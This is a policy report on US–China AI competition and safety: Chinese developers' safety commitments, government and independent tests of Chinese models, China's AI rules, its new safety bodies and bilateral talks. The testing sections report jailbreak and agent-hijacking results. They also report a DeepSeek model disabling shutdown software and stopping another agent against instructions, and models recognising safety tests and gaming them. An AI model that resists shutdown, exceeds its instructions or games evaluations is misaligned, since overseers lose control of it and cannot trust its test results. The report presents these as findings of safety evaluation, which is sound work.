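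The writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, questions how much a victory would be worth. He thinks the United States could well win a race that only it was running, by a year or two. But he asks what it would do next, since China would soon catch up unless the United States was prepared to stop it.

### Has American policy pushed China to race?

The evidence is strongest for self-reliance as China's goal. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, while Huawei's shipments grew. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly including the Taiwan Strait.

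American policy has also hindered Chinese supporters of safety rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. This is one person's account. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, on the Entity List, which further complicated cooperation.

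Other evidence suggests that China's push for self-reliance predates American chip controls. The State Council's 2017 plan already sought world leadership in AI and identified high-end chips as a weakness, five years before the first broad controls. The controls probably made self-reliance more urgent.

There is also little sign so far that they have pushed the government from self-reliance into a race to superintelligence. AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan still put applications first, even though both came after years of American controls and after R1 had shown what Chinese developers could do. The *Qiushi* article came later still and treated an intelligence explosion as a danger rather than something to pursue. If the American race narrative were changing Beijing's goal, the clearest signs would be a national AGI target with a date or an order to pool the country's best chips in one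 project.

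## What Chinese developers promised on safety and how their models test

Zhipu was the first Chinese company trying to build AGI to promise not to build a model it could not make safe. At the end of 2024, most other leading Chinese developers signed a different set of promises, which had no clause about halting development. Tests since then have mostly found Chinese models easier to misuse than the best American ones. This is partly because Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a developer cannot put filters around a model that runs on someone else's machines.

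### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made voluntary safety promises. Zhipu was the only Chinese company. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company has to set thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models come to them. If it cannot keep the risk below a threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

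The companies also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out their thresholds and procedures, before the Paris summit of February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined a few days before the summit. Singer (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies in 2024, and thought those companies' absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

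### The Alliance's commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by China's industry ministry. The signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. The others were Ant Group, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 4Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Moonshot was not on the list.

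Both sets of promises rely on red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave before its release. The promises differ most on what happens if the experts succeed.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe threats; risk assessment before release and, where appropriate, during training | Red-teaming before each release or update; for large models, a focus on reasoning and on uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
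| Thresholds | Define intolerable risks, with examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if the risk stays above a threshold | No such promise |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Encrypt users' data, watch for tampering with training data, test the company's systems for weaknesses |
| Open models | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
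| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; share more with governments | Disclose safety practices and each model's abilities and limits |
| Outside checks | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders", with no set procedure |

Under the Alliance's wording, a company could treat its baseline as a threshold, but it could also release a model that fell short of it without breaking any promise. Singer suggested that Beijing might consider firm red lines too restrictive while it was trying to use AI to help the economy. The Alliance's commitments are more detailed than the Seoul ones in other areas, particularly data and computer security. They also mention open-source releases, which matter more to Chinese developers than to most of the companies that signed in Seoul.

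Neither set of promises is legally binding, but the Alliance's link to the state gives its promises some extra weight. Singer pointed out that the Alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025 the promises came out again in a revised form, as CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is the network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The revision added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to guard against the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". It also dropped a line from 2024 about studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and it still had no clause about stopping. DeepSeek did not take part in this second round, according to AI Frontiers'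 *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

### What the companies have published

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the Alliance's secretariat. It asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples and encouraged companies to share how they evaluate risks.

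CAICT does not appear to have published each company's answers, so outsiders cannot tell which companies have kept their promises. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). But companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register.

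The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a public document by a fixed date. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them and called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has done the most since then. By December 2025 it was sharing more about how it assessed risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In November 2026, 21 months after the Paris deadline, Zhipu and the consultancy Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for developers that release their models' weights. Three of its eight contributors work at Zhipu, but helping to write the framework does not by itself commit the company to following it.

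DeepSeek has published test results but has made no comparable promise to stop. The Nature version of its R1 paper, published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, included a safety report. DeepSeek rated R1's safety without external filters as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably higher with the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. It also acknowledged that other people could weaken the model's protections by fine-tuning it.

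### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which comes closer to a stopping rule than any other Chinese document. It sets two limits for each kind of risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

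To assess a model's risk, evaluators look at where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. A model that can find software flaws is less worrying in an isolated test environment than when used by a criminal group with access to a company's network.

The laboratory applied this method to recent Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models also stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models crossed it.

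These results are reassuring only about the models of mid-2025. The laboratory updated its tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adding 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and a system that automatically finds and repairs software flaws. The laboratory trains its own models, so it is not a complete outsider. Foreign researchers can check its work more easily because its methods resemble British and American ones and it used test software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The framework does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company.

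### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, has published the most detailed government tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore don't reflect any filters DeepSeek applies in its own app.

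NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, the updated R1, answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. The American models answered 8% in the same test. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models.

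CAISI had an interest in the outcome, since it is part of the Commerce Department and its tasks include helping to secure American leadership in AI. Announcing the results, Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But small choices in test design cannot explain a gap of 94% to 8%, and DeepSeek itself had rated R1 as only moderately safe without filters.

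CAISI's later work doesn't show whether DeepSeek has improved, because its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only ability and cost. Its late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking measured political censorship but not jailbreaks, and a model that censors political topics may still help with malware. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test in one language can miss what a model does in another.

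### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's older models, although the tests differed. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks designed for it, but not as long as closed American models.

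GLM-5.2 did much worse when the purpose was less obvious. In ten longer tasks, CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software without saying they were for a crime, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. Zhipu had not published its own safeguard results for the model.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. The comparison is reasonable for judging how easily a criminal could misuse each model. It is less useful for judging how carefully Zhipu trained GLM-5.2, because some of the American models' advantage came from their filters. It also does not show how GLM-5.2 behaves on Zhipu's own service.

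In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model made ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

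The American models ran without their filters in this test because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. The scores therefore show that K3 was less capable, but do not compare the companies' safeguards. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, since no one was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

### Tests by independent groups

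In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how an updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. Fangcun tested the hosted service through DeepSeek's public API and took no money, computing power or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

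The model did better than earlier versions of V4 in several tests, including ones involving blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another task, it stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that agent alone. The researchers thought the model might put finishing a task ahead of caution.

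Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so it might behave differently in normal use. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, had studied this problem in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that in a few months these companies' models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on the same measure. Good safety results may therefore overstate how safe models from both countries are, and a rising safety score need not mean that a model has become safer.

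Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers around the world. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only 40% of models scored above 80 on safeguards against misuse, and 20% scored below 60. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed above 80 on every test. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty. Concordia works with Zhipu and the Shanghai laboratory, so it has reasons to be kind to Chinese developers. That makes its finding in favour of two American families more convincing.

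Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by early 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was not. Chinese institutions have also criticised Chinese models. A major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks expert reviewers to judge AI companies. No Chinese company ranked in the top three of its December 2025 index. The reviewers praised some practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Zhipu was more transparent than the other Chinese companies and had built some safety research into its products.

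### What a safeguard can do once the weights are public

A developer can protect a model in two ways. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training becomes part of the weights. It can also add protections to its service, such as filters that check questions and answers, or staff who find and close suspicious accounts.

Someone who downloads the weights gets only the first kind of protection, and can change the weights so that the model no longer refuses. CAISI therefore described its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Releasing a safer version also does not replace the copies people already have.

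The most important safety decisions about an open-weight model therefore come before its release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model can do, and decide whether to publish the weights. A stopping threshold is more useful to an open-weight developer than to a closed one, which can still add filters or withdraw a model after release. The Alliance's promise of "appropriate" measures for open-source work does not help a company decide whether to publish.

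Kimi K3 shows how a developer could leave time for outside tests before releasing a model's weights. The two governments published their assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot opened its service but before it released the weights. Moonshot then released them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But K3 could not do the most dangerous things that the best American models could, which made the release an easier decision. Moonshot had signed neither set of commitments, so neither would have required it to wait if the testers had found something alarming.

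How much harm public weights can do depends on the model's capabilities. In July 2026 AISI wrote that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before the best hacking abilities of the time might become available without the same safeguards. Jack Clark, who quoted the passage in *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis’ big policy plan* (2026), co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI has no such interest. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued that Chinese open models did not yet seem able to do much damage, although later ones could, and that trying to ban them would be futile. The weights that OpenAI and Nvidia publish raise the same problem.

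### How American developers compare

The leading American companies give outsiders more to examine. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one developer, evidently American, listed nine outside testers, including CAISI, AISI and the research group METR. No Chinese developer is known to have opened an unreleased model to so many. But the longest continuous access any of the nine had was two to three weeks, and the institute's reviewers thought that outside testers across the industry were not truly independent.

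American companies have also fallen short of their promises. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called for an end to "backsliding on pause commitments" and criticised Meta for discouraging employees from speaking out about safety. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public the same summer. Both companies train their models to refuse such attacks and add filters to the versions they sell.

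The public knows about those breaches partly because the companies published reports on them. Chinese developers have disclosed no similar breaches, but they publish much less about their internal tests, so the lack of disclosures is weak evidence that none have happened.

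## China's AI rules and its new safety bodies

Chinese developers make safety promises voluntarily, but they must go through the government before opening a chatbot to the public in China. The binding rules deal mainly with what a chatbot may write, but the government has so far mostly offered advice on weapons and loss of control.

### How a chatbot gets approved

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and several ministries issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China, but not to research or to tools that a business uses without offering them to the public. They include no general licensing requirement, but services that could influence public opinion, including almost any public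 chatbot, need a security assessment and an official filing.

The national standard behind the filing is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It is not legally binding, though ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* noted that it might become binding in practice.

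Before a company in China offers a new model as a chatbot, it checks the training data. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' guide to the relevant standard, people review 4,000 samples by hand and software scans a tenth of the data. More than 98% of the scanned data must pass.

Next the company tests the model with 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also asks 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A further test uses harmless questions, including some about Chinese history and the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. This prevents the company from passing by making the model refuse everything.

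The company can run these tests itself or hire someone to do it. China Briefing describes a market of intermediaries who prepare the filing paperwork and carry out assessments. The company then sends its report to the CAC's provincial office, which passes it to the national regulator. The authorities also test the model before release. Filing can amount to asking for permission, as Baidu's six-month wait for Ernie Bot shows.

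After approval, the company has to keep filtering what users type and what the model produces. It maintains a list of banned keywords and updates it weekly.

These rules apply more clearly to chatbots than to model weights. A developer that only posts a model for download may not be offering a service to the public in China. Someone who builds a chatbot on the model for the public in China would have to file, but a user in the United States would not.

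### What the tests leave out

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate for the service's purpose. The keyword list has to cover only the first two groups.

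CSET, which translated a draft of the standard, concluded that it dealt with some cybersecurity problems but focused mainly on content the Communist Party objects to. Some of that content, such as hate speech and defamation, also worries people in democracies. The standard's 31 risks do not include a model carrying out a cyberattack, deceiving its developers or resisting a shutdown.

A question about making a bomb could still turn up in the refusal test, under terrorism or other illegal content. The pass mark is a poor safeguard against such questions, however. Suppose a model wrongly answers a dangerous question 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it answers at least once in 20 attempts is

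1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but someone who wants to make a weapon needs only one good answer.

An earlier version of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks. These included AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and the use of AI to make malware or biological weapons, but the document set no test for any of them.

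### Labels, companions and the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese law has required labels on AI-generated content. Companies must add a visible or audible notice wherever the content might mislead people, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for these labels and warn users when a post appears to be AI-generated.

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentioned AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms and risk monitoring. It gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules, but the article on AI creates no specific duties for developers.

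The newest rules cover services that imitate a human companion. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, watch for signs of emotional dependence, and have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents, evidently because of the rules.

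### Advice on weapons and loss of control

The Chinese government discusses extreme risks most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The first edition, from September 2024, divided risks into those inside AI systems, such as unreliable models and poisoned data, and those that arise from their use. It already mentioned that AI might help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it advised developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. It also mentioned that a future system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

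The second edition, from September 2025, expands on both dangers. It warns that a model's broad training data and tools for looking up more information could together give terrorists weapons knowledge that existing controls are meant to keep from them. It also adds a general principle that AI must stay under human control and must not threaten human survival. It says people should keep the final decision and operators should be able to intervene quickly in an emergency. The committee also warned that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can adapt such models.

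The framework covers risks close to those Western safety researchers worry about, but no company has to follow it. It contains no test for when a model has become too dangerous and no penalty for releasing such a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines are more specific, but they are also voluntary.

### Does China regulate AI more than the United States?

The claim is true of public chatbots. The United States has no national equivalent of the filing, and its federal government relies on voluntary tests and the unenforceable accord of September 2026. But American states have gone further than Beijing in some areas.

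| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Government clearance before release | Required for most public chatbots | Not required |
| Political content | Companies must filter it | No comparable rule |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Required nationwide | No general federal rule; California has one for large providers |
| Companion chatbots | National rules | State laws, including one in California |
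| Published plan for catastrophic risks | Not required | Required of large developers in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Models used only inside a company | Outside the 2023 measures | California requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks |

The last row matters because developers may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. A Chinese developer could use such a model to automate its research without filing anything under the 2023 measures. California's SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

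China therefore regulates AI more than the United States does, but mostly for different purposes. Its rules are poor evidence that Beijing is guarding against catastrophe while Washington does nothing. They also weaken the argument of Americans who expect safety rules to lose the race, since Chinese companies have come close to the frontier under a system that can delay a product for months, though they might have done better without it.

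### A coalition instead of an institute

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit in England, which China also attended. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of such institutes. China had no national institute and was not a member.

Chinese experts had meanwhile been competing to create a Chinese AI safety institute. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe rival bids, new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In July 2024 a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers took as a sign that a national testing body was coming.

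The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its debut on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists its eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
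- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- CAICT, the think tank that collected companies' safety promises
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

The last of these surprised Singer and colleagues because it works mainly on industrial policy and had done little on AI. They thought it might have been included to provide administrative support, or to argue for development against the members more concerned with safety.

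CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where several of its leading figures are based. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, warned a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, an expert on technology policy, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, has been the association's main public voice, although she does not appear on its website. She described the association as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and wrote that it had government support. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission later confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers, but the association's exact relationship with the government remains unclear.

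The founders balanced two audiences in the name, which puts "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so officials concerned with censorship or hacking can support "AI safety" without thinking about AI escaping human control.

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris was more explicit. It called for scientific agreement on red lines, and for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had set up institutes weeks earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

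The two city institutes did not join the association. The Shanghai institute opened in July 2024 and the Beijing one, Beijing-AISI, in September. Beijing-AISI appears to test Chinese models for safety. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Institute of Automation and also one of CnAISDA's listed experts.

### How it compares with the British and American bodies

| Function | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
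|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Coalition of existing institutions | New government body | Part of the US Commerce Department |
| Money and staff | No separate budget or staff known in 2025 | £50 million a year and over 100 staff | Commerce Department staff |
| Testing models | Left to its members | Yes | Yes |
| Research | Left to its members | Yes | Yes |
| Talks with foreign institutes | Main function | One function among several | One function among several |
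| Power to stop a release | No | No | No |

The British and American bodies can do far more by themselves than CnAISDA can. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, they could test it within a week, while CnAISDA would have had to ask one of its members to test it. Three members (the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy) had experience with safety testing, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of Chinese tests sometimes unclear.

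None of the three bodies can block a model. The regulator that can is the CAC, which decides whether a chatbot may open to the public and looks mainly at content. The experts who worry most about catastrophe belong to an association with no say in that decision. If Beijing wanted to control extreme risks, it could add a few tests from the Shanghai laboratory to the CAC's existing filing process without setting up a new agency.

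### A safety body or a diplomatic front?

DigiChina, writing just before the Paris event, saw CnAISDA mainly as a bid for "a seat at the table". The lack of a Chinese institute had helped keep China out of technical discussions, and the association's website said its job was to represent the country in them. The site was only in English, which is odd for a body meant to influence Chinese companies.

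Singer and colleagues agreed that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China internationally, and thought the government backed it mostly for that reason. But they also considered it a victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years and now had an official platform. They saw signs of influence in the Politburo's April 2025 call for systems to monitor AI risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. The call is some evidence of influence, but the party had also called for safety supervision before CnAISDA existed.

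The same three researchers were more cautious after the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. CnAISDA had held well-attended panels there on subjects such as how to verify an international agreement, and had reissued the companies' safety promises. But the researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world. They thought China put economic growth ahead of frontier safety in both its domestic policy and its diplomacy.

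The Chinese institute seems to be a diplomatic front run by sincere experts. Yao and Xue signed warnings about AI before China had an institute to promote, so their concern is unlikely to be a pose. But the government gave them only a way to talk to foreigners, with no laboratory or role in approving models. This has some value because foreign institutes now know whom to call. American institutes have reason to be careful, because one of the Chinese institute's members, the Beijing Academy, is on the Entity List.

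### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's larger diplomatic effort focuses more on access to AI than on preventing catastrophe. At the July 2025 conference, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It called for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for poorer countries, with the United Nations at the centre. It also proposed common systems for testing AI risks, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies, but it set no obligations.

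Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Iran, Vietnam and six others soon followed, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. No G7 or European Union member was among the signatories. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping had launched in 2023.

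Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analysed the agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, encourage open-source development, and coordinate rules and technical standards. Addressing AI's risks is the last of its four stated purposes. It has a secretariat and a council on which every member has a seat, but no inspectors or laboratory.

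The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. If 38 countries belonged, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes could carry a decision. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. With three members, two could meet and decide everything, which Magliveras thought would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

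On 6 November 2026, China became the first of the agreement's then 38 signatories to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month, Vesti reported. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gave 26 November as the day the agreement would take effect, but it gave the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

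Many of WAICO's members have little AI industry, and China can offer them cheap open models, equipment and training. In July Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European industry, asked whether members would help shape the rules or just adopt Chinese ones. A shared standard would make it easier for Chinese companies to sell abroad. Washington hopes its own export packages will do the same for American companies.

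WAICO could also spread safety practices, since a government that adopts Chinese standards might adopt their tests too. At present those tests mostly cover content. Because the United States has not joined, WAICO cannot set limits for the companies that build the most capable models.

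## US–China talks and proposals to slow down together

Limits on the most capable AI models would need agreement between the United States and China, whose companies build them. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in 2024, then did not meet on it again for over two years. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but neither has publicly agreed to slow development.

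### Geneva, Lima and the gap in 2025

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

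The two presidents got a more definite result in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise covered only that decision and placed no limits on AI in the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. Neither side could check whether the other was keeping it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep to such a rule. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground.

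The US and Chinese governments did not resume talks on AI in 2025. In July 2026, Reuters learned of a meeting planned for September that would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

### What the two governments say they agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026. Officials followed up in September during the eighth round of trade negotiations, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Neither side revealed much about the discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the meeting "very successful," according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with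 China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), while Beijing described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

After the summit, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

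The two governments also had different aims for the dialogue. Bessent wanted to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Guo called the talks an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and wanted the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent's list is narrower and would be easier to turn into procedures.

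On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful even without a treaty, since both countries already have institutions that test models.

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place by November as planned. On 17 November the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But accounts of the summit mention no separate session of experts. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research,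 told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to" in Washington.

Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This would go well beyond the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two militaries have had more regular contact. In November, their officials met in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

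### What the incident channel still lacks

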